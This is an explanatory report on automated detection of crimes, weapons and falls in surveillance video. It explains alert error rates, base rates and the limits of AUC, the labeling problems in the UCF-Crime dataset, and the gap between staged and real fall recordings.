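# Automated recognition of crime and public-safety events in video

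## What a video alarm is and how its errors are counted

Automated event recognition software searches camera footage for events such as a drawn gun, a fight, a theft or a fall, and alerts a person in a control room when it finds a likely case. The alert gives the camera number, the time and the name of the event, usually with a picture. At ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection, the operator sees an image with a green box around the suspected gun. The operator enlarges it, then either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the alert as a false positive.

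In *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), Britain's Home Office was already promoting such software as a remedy for "operator overload", the growing workload of the people who watch CCTV. But an alert means only that a number computed from the picture passed a limit somebody chose. Several things have to go right for that number to correspond to a crime or an emergency, and several more for anyone to respond sensibly to it.

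### From camera to response

Some errors arise before any analysis starts, because the camera doesn't capture the evidence. Bad light or a passer-by can hide it. ZeroEyes' software cannot detect a concealed or holstered weapon, and the company's rule of thumb is that an object must fill at least 0.1% of the frame (one still picture from the video). In a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 2,070 pixels, or a patch roughly 45 pixels square.

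A model, a program that has learned from examples, then converts the picture or a short run of pictures into a score. Small objects and similar shapes make errors more likely at this step. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a baseline object detector reached 0.410 on a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, but only 0.153 on small objects.

*From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (2026) points out that detectors that work from body posture produce uncalibrated scores, not probabilities. A higher score means more suspicious, but not by any fixed amount, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that something is wrong.

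Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Lowering it catches more events but also produces more false alerts. No single threshold suits every use, because missing a gun and wrongly suspecting a shopper have very different consequences. ZeroEyes prioritizes detection over avoiding false positives and relies on its analysts to filter them out. The shoplifting researchers tested a rule that directly penalizes thresholds for producing false positives, since too many alerts can overwhelm shop staff.

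Scores also fluctuate from frame to frame, so without some cleaning a single fight could set off dozens of alerts. In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) smooth the scores, apply a threshold, take a majority vote within a short window and discard any detection shorter than a minimum duration. These steps may also remove a real but very brief event, such as a shove.

A person then checks the alert before anyone goes to respond, a step called human verification. At Omnilert, another gun-detection company, monitoring staff review each alert and pass it to school security staff, and school officials decide whether to involve the police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). A reviewer can confirm a false alert or dismiss a real one, and has little time to decide. ZeroEyes advertises verification in as little as three to five seconds. Omnilert argues that false positives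 depend partly on who reviews an alert and on whether they can watch the video from before and after it. The company has an obvious interest in spreading the blame beyond its detector, but the point seems right to me as a matter of procedure.

A second look with more context lets reviewers catch mistakes they could not detect from a single enlarged picture, but the response can still go wrong afterward. In October 2025, police allegedly detained four teenagers at gunpoint outside Kenwood High School in Maryland over an alert that was no longer in force.

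### Three ways of deciding

Finding an object is the simplest task, and one clear frame can be enough. A gun detector is trained on still images in which people have drawn a box around each weapon, and it outputs its own boxes, each with a score.

A punch or a fall has no fixed shape, and a raised arm in a single frame could be part of a punch, a wave or a catch. Action-recognition models therefore use movement over time, and they learn from short clips labeled with the action. Being able to recognize actions does not make these models good at detecting objects. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) tested action-recognition models on gun footage, found that they performed poorly, and added an object detector to locate the weapon.

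Anomaly detection scores footage by how far it departs from what is normal, with or without naming the event. Many models learn from ordinary footage alone, so nobody has to collect examples of every offence. They learn to reconstruct or predict people's movements, and their error on new footage becomes the score. Others learn from weak labels, which mark a video as containing an event but don't give its time. However, an unusual event is not necessarily dangerous. Rashidi (2026) notes in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* that the "anomalies" in standard test footage include a bicycle on a walkway and a person running. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* that running may be normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area.

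### Counting right and wrong alerts

Cut the footage into clips, and each clip either contains a real event or does not, and either produces an alert or does not. Four measures follow from those counts:

- Recall is the share of real events that produce an alert.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that produce an alert.
- The base rate is the share of all clips that contain a real event.

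The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that trigger an alert, so a rate of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of alerts are correct. There may be so many harmless clips that 0.1% of them outnumber the correct alerts.

The counting also needs rules about what one alarm is. In the Home Office's trials a system had ten seconds from the start of an event to report it, and any later alarm counted as false. A burst of false alarms counted at most once every five seconds. The Home Office then combined recall *r* and precision *p* into one figure:

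$$F_1 = \frac{(\alpha + 1)\,r\,p}{r + \alpha\,p}$$

The weight α, which the guide calls "recall bias", was higher for systems that only triggered a recording for later viewing, because false alarms matter less there. The guide's sample entry is a parked-vehicle detector with a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.80 and an α of 0.55, which gives a score of 0.59. A different window or weight would have given the same software a different score.

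### A million clips

Suppose a million clips contain 10 real events, and a system has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 9 of the events and raises about 1,000 false alerts on the 999,990 harmless clips. Its precision is 9 out of 1,009 alerts, or about 0.9%.

Now keep the software the same and change only how common the events are.

| Real events in a million clips | Events caught | False alerts | Precision |
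|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

With events 100 times as common, nearly half the alerts are correct. The general rule is a multiplication:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{real events}}{\text{harmless clips}}$$

The first fraction on the right depends on the system and its chosen threshold, and is 900 in this example. The second is the base rate, which depends on the place and is about one in 100,000 here. For even half the alerts to be correct at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one harmless clip in 111,000.

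The bottom row of the table resembles many laboratory tests. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 unseen images. Only 444 of those images contained no weapon, so about 80% of them did. No school corridor has a base rate anywhere near that, and the 94.3% cannot carry over to one. (The complete system also applies a stricter filter and waits for confirmation over several frames, which should cut the false alerts by an amount that the image test does not measure.)

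The number of cameras matters as much as how rare the events are. If each clip lasts ten seconds, 100 cameras produce a million clips in about 28 hours, and the example system raises a false alert about every 100 seconds. Baltimore County's public schools connected more than 7,000 cameras to Omnilert, according to Matthews. That many cameras would produce a million ten-second clips in about 24 minutes, so a system that large needs a false-positive rate far below 0.1% to be usable. This arithmetic doesn't account for the way real false alerts cluster, since one misleading poster can trigger the same camera all day.

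Human verification is a second filter with its own error rates. Suppose a reviewer checks the 1,009 alerts and correctly judges 99% of the real ones and 99% of the false ones. About 10 false alerts and roughly 9 real ones get through, so around half of the responses are still to false alerts. At five seconds per alert, the review takes 84 minutes.

### Why a high AUC is not enough

Research on anomaly detection mostly reports AUC instead, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC equals the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. Because it compares one positive with one negative at a time, AUC does not depend on the base rate. Ranking clips only by whether they raised an alert, and counting ties as half, gives the system in the example an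 AUC of about 95%, even though more than 99% of its alerts are false.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools that assess people's risk of violence. With an AUC of 0.70, precision is roughly 70% when half the people assessed later commit violence, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do.

AUC also averages over thresholds that no control room would use. *MuST-VAD* (Hashimoto, Nishimura and Kurokawa, 2026) compares detectors on UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance videos. Three models with AUCs between 87% and 89% caught only 11% to 17% of the anomalous frames when the false-positive rate was capped at 1%, which is ten times the rate in the worked example. Counting by frames is somewhat harsh, because an operator needs only one good alert per event. But a 1% false-positive rate still means 36 seconds of false detections per camera in every hour of harmless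 video.

Another problem is that the usual AUC calculation pools all the test videos, so it nearly always compares an anomalous frame with a normal frame from a different video. Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, calculated that pairs from the same video make up less than 0.4% of the comparisons on four common benchmarks. They then trained classifiers that give every frame of a video the same score and so cannot locate an event within it. The best of these reached AUCs of 81% to 97%, depending on the benchmark.

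A model watching a live camera has the opposite task of picking out the abnormal minute from that camera's own ordinary footage. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, found that every model they examined scored normal videos differently depending on recording properties such as resolution and colour encoding. They warn that such a model might raise false alarms constantly on some cameras and miss events on others.

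Rashidi directly tested how well detectors work on a new camera, using deliberately simple ones that measured how far each frame lay from normal training footage. The average AUC was 0.704 when the training and test footage came from the same dataset and 0.499, no better than guessing, when they came from different ones. This drop is more informative than the false-alarm rate, which had a median of about 31,931 an hour at 90% recall. That rate is high partly because the detectors were simple and partly because Rashidi counted each wrongly flagged frame as an alarm, without smoothing, at ten frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour.

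Rashvand and colleagues counted whole events instead. Three posture-based models had frame-level AUCs of about 62% to 64% on one benchmark, and fewer than 10% of the events the models reported matched a real one, even under a lenient rule for overlap in time. Those AUCs are low, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models, but events are the right unit for a control room, where people respond to incidents.

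### Recognising an event and identifying a person

Event recognition does not require knowing who anyone is. It labels what is happening in a picture, whereas identification establishes who is in it, typically by measuring a face and comparing it with stored records. The two can be technically separate. The posture-based models that Rashvand and colleagues tested, for example, use the positions of a person's joints and discard the face.

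Vendors emphasize this difference. Matthews reports that Omnilert's software looks for objects and does not identify people by their faces, and ZeroEyes says that it uses no biometric identification. France's statute for the 2024 Olympics also made this distinction. It allowed software to detect eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, weapons and people on the ground after a fall, but excluded facial recognition and all other biometric identification. The CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, had asked for the exclusion, partly because of the loss of anonymity in public places and error rates that can vary with gender or skin colour. Authorised agents also had to check every alert before anyone acted on it.

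A ban on identification keeps an alert from turning into a database search, but it does much less for someone the software has wrongly flagged, because a police officer with a photograph and a location does not need a name to find them. A ZeroEyes alert contains the camera's exact location and a picture, which the company recommends to first responders as a description of the individual and the weapon. A face can appear in that picture, and a customer may run separate facial-recognition software on the same cameras.

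## How a crime detector is trained: the UCF-Crime videos

Researchers who train detectors from weak labels most often use the UCF-Crime videos. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) introduced the dataset and a method for learning from it in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, and later detectors build on both. They wanted examples of harmful events as well as ordinary ones because nobody can film every ordinary behaviour in advance, and a model trained on only some ordinary behaviours raises alarms at the rest.

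### Found footage

Ten annotators searched YouTube and LiveLeak, a site known for graphic clips, for each type of event. They varied the search terms slightly, using both "car crash" and "road accident", for example, and repeated the searches in French, Russian, Chinese and other languages with Google's translator. They removed news footage, compilations, pranks, edited clips, hand-held camera footage and any video in which the event was unclear. That left 950 anomalous videos, and they gathered 950 normal ones under the same rules.

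The whole collection runs to 128 hours, or about four minutes per video. A single camera records that much in less than five and a half days. The anomalous half has 13 classes:

| Class | Videos | Of which in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Road accident | 150 | 23 |
| Shooting | 50 | 23 |
| Explosion | 50 | 21 |
| Shoplifting | 50 | 21 |
| Burglary | 100 | 13 |
| Arson | 50 | 9 |
| Robbery | 150 | 5 |
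| Stealing | 100 | 5 |
| Arrest | 50 | 5 |
| Fighting | 50 | 5 |
| Vandalism | 50 | 5 |
| Assault | 50 | 3 |
| Abuse | 50 | 2 |

Not all of these are crimes. A road accident may not be one, and an arrest is usually lawful police work. The test set has 150 normal videos and 140 anomalous ones. Four classes supply 88 of the anomalous videos and robbery supplies only five, so a good overall score is weak evidence of how well a detector recognizes robbery. *Auditing Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion* (2026) makes the related point that one score across such varied events can mix very different kinds of visual evidence.

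The only label the method uses for each of the 1,610 training videos is "anomalous" or "normal". Several annotators marked the first and last frame of each event in the anomalous test videos, and the researchers averaged their answers.

### Learning the moment from a label without a time

The training method is a form of multiple-instance learning, which treats each video as a "bag" of segments. Every segment of a normal video is harmless, while at least one segment of an anomalous video shows the event, but nobody has marked which one.

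Sultani and colleagues cut every video into 32 equal segments, which last about 7.5 seconds in a four-minute video and nearly two minutes in an hour-long one. An existing action-recognition network, C3D, turns every 16 frames (about half a second) into 4,096 numbers that describe appearance and motion. The software averages these numbers over each segment, and a small three-layer network, the only part trained on UCF-Crime, converts the average into a score between 0 and 1.

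It learns from pairs of videos, one anomalous and one normal. The highest-scoring segment of the anomalous video should outscore the highest-scoring segment of the normal one. If the anomalous video's segments have scores *a* and the normal video's have scores *n*, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - \max_i a_i + \max_i n_i\bigr) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (a_i - a_{i+1})^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i a_i$$

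The first term is the ranking rule. The second, the smoothness term, penalises jumps between neighbouring segments, since an event doesn't normally flicker on and off. The third is the sparsity term. It penalises high scores in general, because most of an anomalous video is usually uneventful. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, are 0.00008. (The full formula also penalises large weights inside the network, a standard precaution against memorising the training videos.)

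Here is an invented example with four segments per video instead of 32:

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery video | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.4 |
| Normal video | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The highest scores in the two videos are 0.7 and 0.5, so the ranking term is 1 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.8. The squared jumps in the robbery video are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, which sum to 0.26, and its scores sum to 1.6. Multiplied by their weights, the two penalties add only about 0.00015 to the loss.

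Training then adjusts the network to raise the 0.7 and lower the 0.5. The other six segments have almost no influence on this step. If the two scores move to 0.9 and 0.1, the normal video's highest score becomes the 0.2 in segment 3, and the ranking term falls to 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. The term reaches zero only when the top robbery segment scores 1 and the top normal segment scores 0.

The normal segment that scored 0.5 is the most suspicious-looking harmless moment in its video, perhaps a customer reaching quickly into a coat for a wallet. Lowering its score trains the network to give low scores to lawful look-alikes, which are lawful acts with the same visible pattern as an offence. The network can learn this only if the normal videos contain such acts.

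Now suppose the robbery happens in segment 4, and segment 3 only shows a delivery van pulling up. The loss is still 0.8, and the training step raises the score for delivery vans. Training on other videos should correct the mistake, because vans also appear in normal footage, where a high score increases the loss. But this correction doesn't happen for things that appear mainly in the anomalous videos, such as a particular kind of shop or the grey picture of a night camera.

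### Finding the event and naming it

On the test videos, the method reached a frame-level AUC of 75.41%. The ranking rule accounts for nearly all of that score, since the method still reached 74.44% without the smoothness and sparsity terms. Two earlier methods that learned only from normal footage scored 65.51% and 50.6%.

A plain classifier, trained with every clip from an anomalous video labeled as anomalous, scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Most of those clips showed nothing unusual, a problem the bags are meant to solve.

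At a threshold of 0.5, the method's false-alarm rate on normal test videos was 1.9%. If the researchers counted by frames, as they did for AUC, that means about 68 seconds of false detections per camera per hour. The detector missed a burglar climbing through an office window at night, and raised false alarms in the same video when insects flew in front of the lens. It also raised false alarms in another video when people gathered in a street to watch a relay race.

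Naming the event went much worse. Sultani and colleagues took 50 videos from each class, used three quarters for training and the rest for testing, and rotated the split four times. Giving each test video the class of its nearest match among the training videos was right 23.0% of the time, and a network built for action recognition was right 28.4% of the time. Random guessing among 13 equally common classes would be right about 7.7% of the time.

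The researchers blame low resolution, the length of the videos, and the variety of viewpoints and lighting. Having fewer than 40 training videos per class probably contributed too. The models also date from 2018. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) have since tried small vision-language models on the same classes in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*. But some of the confusion comes from the classes themselves. An arrest can look like an assault by people in uniform. Each video also has only one class name, even when it contains several events, such as a robbery that includes a shooting.

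### Labels from a search box

The four theft classes, robbery, burglary, stealing and shoplifting, overlap most and make up 400 of the 950 anomalous videos. In everyday use, robbery involves force or a threat, burglary involves entering a building, shoplifting happens in a shop, and stealing covers the rest (legal definitions make finer distinctions). A camera may record only what all four have in common, a person carrying something away. The evidence that the person broke in, threatened somebody or left a shop without paying may be outside the frame or before the clip starts.

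The class names came from the collection stage, when annotators searched for one event at a time. Search results depend heavily on what uploaders write, which may be as vague as "thief caught on camera". A clip with that title could turn up in a search for burglary, robbery or stealing, and its class could depend on which search found it first. Translation blurs the classes further. The French word *vol*, for example, covers theft in general, and speakers add words to specify an armed robbery or a break-in.

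Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, tested the labels by having new annotators watch all 950 anomalous videos and assign each one to a crime class or to "normal". The annotators weren't told that every video was supposed to contain an anomaly. They judged at least 75 of the 250 stealing, shoplifting and burglary videos (30%) to be normal.

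In one of these videos, a person puts clothes into a bag and leaves the frame, and may have paid out of view. In another, a group carries objects out of a house, with no sign of a break-in. In a third, someone takes boxes from a doorway, and the viewer can't tell whether the boxes are theirs. Liu and colleagues accept that these videos show crimes, so the labels are probably correct, but the evidence for them isn't visible in the footage.

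Such videos survived a filter that removed unclear events, probably because the original annotators knew which search had produced each clip. A man with boxes would have looked like a thief in a clip found by searching for "stealing". Liu and colleagues don't include robbery among the three classes they single out, presumably because a threat or a weapon is often visible.

Ambiguous videos also affect what the detector learns. When the doorway video is used in training, at least one of its segments has to score higher than every segment of a normal video. Training therefore raises the score of whatever that segment shows, which may be a man picking up boxes or just the doorway. With enough such examples, a detector could learn to flag people collecting their own parcels.

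The selection of footage also distorts the collection in the opposite direction. People upload clips that are worth watching, and the filter then removed unclear ones, so explosions and car crashes are probably more obvious in UCF-Crime than on a typical camera. The filter may also have missed some edited footage. Abdulaziz and Bondarev marked 163 videos as having cuts, zooms or a camera that follows its subject, and 373 as having one continuous view. They left the rest out of this comparison. Some of the 163 may simply show an operator steering a security camera. Some staged clips may also remain, because the annotators could remove only the pranks they recognised.

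### Crime scenes without a crime

Liu and colleagues say that good normal surveillance video is hard to find because few people upload footage in which nothing happens. They also point out that UCF-Crime has no pairs of normal and anomalous videos from the same place. For example, it may include a robbery in a cramped grocery shop but no normal footage of that shop. A detector can then reduce its loss by giving high anomaly scores to any cramped grocery shop.

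To see how far a detector can come to rely on location, Liu and colleagues used the ShanghaiTech dataset, which has both normal and anomalous footage from each of its 13 locations. They trained a detector on ten locations, using only normal footage from six and only anomalous footage from the other four. Its AUC on the three remaining locations was 94.55%. They then tested it on anomalous footage from the first six locations and normal footage from the other four. Its AUC fell to 16.35%, far worse than guessing, which means it ranked normal footage above anomalous footage about five times out of six. The experiment was designed to produce this failure and used only ten training locations, but the test on new locations did not reveal the problem.

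UCF-Crime has far more locations, so the researchers checked whether variety cures the problem. They took still frames from anomalous training videos and used an AI video generator to make 100 clips of harmless activity in the same places, such as a cleaner walking around where an explosion had occurred. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rates of weakly trained detectors rose sharply:

| Detector | Original test set | Generated harmless clips |
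|---|---|---|
| UR-DMU | 1.1% | 18.0% |
| MGFN | 3.3% | 30.0% |
| VadCLIP | 2.4% | 44.2% |
| PEL | 0.5% | 56.2% |
| RTFM | 12.9% | 82.3% |
| CLIP-TSA | 5.5% | 100% |

The generated clips may exaggerate the effect. They are sharper than most old security footage, and Abdulaziz and Bondarev found that every detector they examined tended to give sharper normal videos higher scores. A detector that flags every clip, as CLIP-TSA did, may be reacting to something about generated video in general. The comparison is also a worst case, because the clips show places from the training set. Still, when UR-DMU's training included the times of the events, its false-alarm rate on these clips fell to 13.6%. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, the rate was zero with those times and 17.1% with weak labels. This suggests that the missing times cause some of the false alarms.

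Night footage is a second shortcut. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared only normal footage and found that every detector tended to score black-and-white videos, mostly from infrared or night cameras, higher than colour ones. GS-MoE, the detector with the best benchmark result, did so in about 83% of comparisons.

The effect on the benchmark is modest. When the researchers compared colour frames only with colour frames and grey only with grey, the average AUC fell by 2.7 percentage points. The same check on other scene properties changed it by about one point or less. The effect in practice could be larger, because using a single threshold for a whole building would produce more false alerts from cameras that switch to infrared at night.

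### The best score and the case against it

GS-MoE, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2025, had a frame-level AUC of 91.58%, the highest among the trained detectors in Abdulaziz and Bondarev's comparison. The three models from 2026 in the same comparison scored between 88% and 90%.

Some reported scores are higher, but they measure something different. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*, report 92.90% for a system with no training on these videos, but they score whole videos and don't require the system to find when the event happens. Liu and colleagues report 93.7% for GlanceVAD, which learns from extra hints about when events happen, and they excluded three classes from that figure.

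Much of the rise from 75% to 91% came from better descriptions of the footage. Abdulaziz and Bondarev retrained a minimal multiple-instance detector of the 2018 type on the output of VideoMAE v2, a newer video network, and it reached 85.48%. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without changing the basic training idea.

On this test set, GS-MoE beat each of the 15 other models by more than chance would explain. To check this, Abdulaziz and Bondarev drew 290 videos at random from the 290 in the test set, allowing repeats, recalculated every detector's AUC, and repeated the process 1,000 times. But the test set is too small to settle most other comparisons. Among the six models that used VideoMAE v2, no two could be reliably separated by the standard AUC. Nor could any two models with a gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points, although recent papers claim progress by margins of that size.

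The more serious objection is that the standard AUC mostly compares frames from different videos. When Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared frames only within the same video, GS-MoE fell to 86.79% and the other models to between 68% and 80%. DSANet, one of the 2026 models, scored 89.44% on the standard measure but only 69.81% within videos, which put it behind most of the models it had beaten. Abdulaziz and Bondarev recommend keeping AUC and publishing the within-video figure beside the usual one, which takes little extra work because it uses the same scores.

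Any frame-level figure also depends on where annotators think an event starts and stops. Jain, Dabouei and Xu (2024), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Video Anomaly Detection with Limited Supervision*, argue that the original labels often leave out the lead-up and the aftermath. In a shooting, for example, they think frames showing a person holding the gun or the injured victim should count as anomalous. Three annotators relabelled each test video on this basis, and the share of anomalous frames rose from 7.58% to 16.55%.

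The lead-up matters most for an alarm. A detector that reacts to the gun before the shot is working well, but the old labels could lower its score for doing so. When Jain and colleagues rescored older detectors, most of the scores changed by less than four points. CLIP-TSA's score dropped from 87.58% to 73.20%, but Liu and colleagues found that it rose slightly when averaged over several sets of labels, including the new ones. The drop may therefore be due more to how Jain and colleagues ran the detector than to the new labels.

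Liu and colleagues measured how closely annotators agree about individual frames in UCF-Crime. The score was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement was about when events end. The typical spread between annotators was half a second for the start of an event and nearly six seconds for the end. This uncertainty about endings matters less when the main goal is a prompt alert.

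AUC does not measure how early in an event a detector raises the alarm. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rearranged one detector's scores within each event, putting the highest first in one version and last in the other. Both versions had an AUC of 90.0%, but in a control room the second could raise the alarm only as the event was ending.

Rashvand and colleagues count events instead of frames. Under their most lenient rule, a reported event matches a real one if their overlap is at least 20% of the total time the two cover. On the NWPUC dataset, the detectors found between 54% and 62% of the real events by this rule, but fewer than one in ten reports matched a real event. An operator would therefore receive roughly nine false reports for each correct one.

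Frame-level AUC doesn't reliably predict what share of a detector's reported events are real. One of the detectors, STG-NF, had an AUC of 61.7% on NWPUC and 52.0%, close to guessing, on another dataset, HuVAD. Yet about 39% of its reported events on HuVAD were real, four times the share on NWPUC, partly because anomalies are more common in HuVAD, which raises precision. Rashvand and colleagues tested only posture-based detectors and did not use UCF-Crime, so their figures don't apply to GS-MoE, but their argument about events doesn't depend on the type of detector.

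In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) object to the task itself, arguing that training a detector on labelled videos from hundreds of places turns anomaly detection into the recognition of a fixed list of actions. Their example is a boxing match, where a fight is normal in the ring but not in the audience. A detector trained on videos labelled "fighting" from all those places cannot learn the difference. Of 46 papers on video anomaly detection at five major conferences in 2024 and 2025, they found none that modelled what is normal at each spot in a particular camera's view.

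They then took four methods with AUCs of 80% to 86% on UCF-Crime and tested them on StreetScene, footage of a single street in which the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. Three of them scored between 49% and 56%. The fourth, VERA, labelled every frame normal, and the researchers gave it an AUC of zero, although counting ties as half would give it 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a system built to detect robberies and explosions would not necessarily react to a badly parked car. But even two methods that first learned the street's ordinary traffic from normal footage reached only 67%.

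## Falls: staged recordings and real accidents

Falling over is not an offence, so detecting a fall doesn't require information about ownership, payment or consent. The only relevant fact that may be missing from the video is whether the person went down on purpose, and a human viewer can often tell. Any remaining difficulty comes from the footage and the training data.

### Speed, posture and stillness

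Many fall detectors work from body pose. One model finds the person in each frame and marks the positions of the joints and other landmarks, typically 17 or 33 points. The rest of the software works only with this stick figure. Shi, Wang and Shi (2025), in *Fall Detection Algorithm Using Enhanced HRNet Combined with YOLO*, combine three measurements:

- The body's height divided by its width in the picture, which is at least 1.5 for someone walking and about 1 or less for someone lying down.
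- The speed at which the centre of the body drops, with a threshold of 350 pixels per second.
- The change in the angle between the torso and the ground, with a threshold of 75 degrees.

Their software reports a fall when the ratio is below 1 and the other two measurements exceed their thresholds. The ratio alone isn't enough, because a person lying down to rest has much the same shape as a person who has fallen. An accidental fall is faster than lying down.

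The right speed threshold, in pixels per second, depends on the person's distance from the camera. Suppose a person's centre drops by 240 pixels in half a second, or 480 pixels per second. At three times the distance, the same fall covers 80 pixels, or 160 per second, and software with a threshold set for the closer fall misses it.

Other detectors also check that the person stays down. *ElderFallGuard* (Riahi, Bappy and Islam, 2025) requires a prone posture for more than three seconds and a sharp drop in movement for more than two. The system then sends caregivers a snapshot and waits several minutes before it can send another. The stillness rule prevents false alarms when someone briefly drops to the floor to pick something up, but it could also miss an injured person who keeps struggling to get up.

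ElderFallGuard's posture classifier and the three alternatives that Riahi and colleagues tried all scored 100% on 1,440 test images. The researchers attribute this partly to controlled conditions and to 12 poses that were easy to tell apart. These perfect scores are weak evidence of how well any of the methods would work in a cluttered bedroom.

Pose detection also fails when the joints are hard to see. In *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, Ryu and Jung (2026) ran a pose detector on nine collections of fall videos. It found a body in only 71% of frames. Their pose-based fall detector had an average AUC of 80% on collections it had not trained on, but only 58% on outdoor CCTV.

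### Why volunteers do the falling

Real falls are hard to record. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that capturing 100 falls takes about 100,000 days of monitoring, or nearly 300 years for one person. Asking frail people to fall on purpose would be dangerous, so researchers film or measure healthy volunteers instead. In *An Unobtrusive Fall Detection and Alerting System Based on Kalman Filter*, which used motion sensors, no volunteer was over 45 and they all landed on a spongy cushion. This softened the impact, so the readings didn't match those of a fall onto a hard floor. *Analysis of Android Device-Based Solutions for Fall Detection* adds that real falls are faster and jerkier than staged ones.

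Real falls are also more complicated than staged ones. *The Effect of Fall Biomechanics on Risk for Hip Fracture* draws on 2,377 filmed falls by residents (average age nearly 83) of two Canadian care homes. In one, a 94-year-old woman tripped while walking, fell forward, and turned on the way down so that she landed on her right hip. A volunteer told to "fall forward" would probably not turn like that.

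*Camera-based fall detection using real-world versus simulated data* (Debard, Mertens and colleagues, 2015) analysed 21 real falls recorded by cameras in the homes of seven older people. The person was using a walking aid in 38% of the falls, and furniture moved in 67%. After the fall, something hid part or all of the person's body in 67% of cases. In 86%, the person stayed on the floor for a long time and needed help to get up. Volunteers in staged recordings usually get up immediately, so these recordings contain very little of the long stillness that matters most.

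Debard and colleagues' detector did much worse on real falls than on staged ones. It found 22 of 25 staged falls, with five false alarms. On the real footage, even after they tuned it to favour recall, it found 13 of 21 falls and raised about 179 false alarms a day. The software located people by subtracting a stored background image, and it often absorbed anyone who sat still for long into that background. Pose detectors don't have that weakness, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

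Cameras miss many falls. *Development and validation of a questionnaire for analyzing real-life falls* reports 2010 figures from the same two Canadian homes, which had cameras only in common areas. In one home, 45% of falls happened in those areas, and the researchers had video of 65% of these, or about 29% of all falls. In the other home, they had video of about 10% of all falls.

### Testing on real accidents

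The most direct test of training on staged falls comes from Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) in *OmniFall*. They relabelled eight public collections of staged falls frame by frame with the same 16 classes, and did the same for 818 test videos of real accidents from a collection of web clips. They then trained a video network, which uses the whole picture instead of a stick figure, on one staged collection at a time. The table compares its recall on footage from the same collection that was not used in training with its results on the accidents.

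| Training collection | Recall on staged falls | Recall on real accidents | False-positive rate on real accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 100% | 56.8% | 5.2% |
| CMDFall | 91.2% | 51.1% | 13.1% |
| GMDCSA24 | 76.5% | 37.8% | 3.3% |
| EDF | 100% | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| UP-Fall | 57.9% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| OCCU | 100% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| CaucaFall | 100% | 8.0% | 1.1% |

Four of the seven networks detected every staged fall, but three of those four missed more than 80% of the real ones. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 0.4%, would mean about six false alerts an hour, because the labelled segments last only 2.4 seconds on average. There should be fewer false alerts in a quiet living room, because the harmless moments in accident clips contain an unusual amount of activity.

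More varied training data improved scores on the accident footage. Schneider and colleagues' best network trained on a single staged collection had an F1 score (which weights recall and precision equally) of 58.8%, and one trained on all eight scored 61.2%. Training on 12,000 clips from a video generator raised the score to 64.2%, and combining them with staged footage raised it to 65.6%. Adding a tenth of the accident footage to the training data brought it to 76.0%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a shortage of suitable examples.

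The accident videos are only a substitute for footage of the falls that matter most, those of frail people. Schneider and colleagues chose clips in which the fall was clearly visible, and people tend to share spectacular accidents. A frail person sliding slowly off a chair is much less noticeable, so detectors could do worse in a care home than on these clips.

Ryu and Jung have since tested newer models on 2,697 clips from nine collections, including 245 of the web accidents. They tested on each collection in turn after training on the other eight. On the accidents, three vision-language models had AUCs of 92%, 94% and 99%, although the test set had only 48 clips. So ranking real falls above other activities no longer looks like the main obstacle.

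Choosing a usable threshold is harder. On staged falls filmed by outdoor CCTV, the same three models detected only 30%, 51% and 52% when Ryu and Jung held the false-positive rate to about 1%. Each clip lasted five seconds, so even that rate would mean about seven false alerts per camera per hour. Ryu and Jung also set the thresholds on the same clips they used to measure the results, so the models would probably do worse on a new camera.

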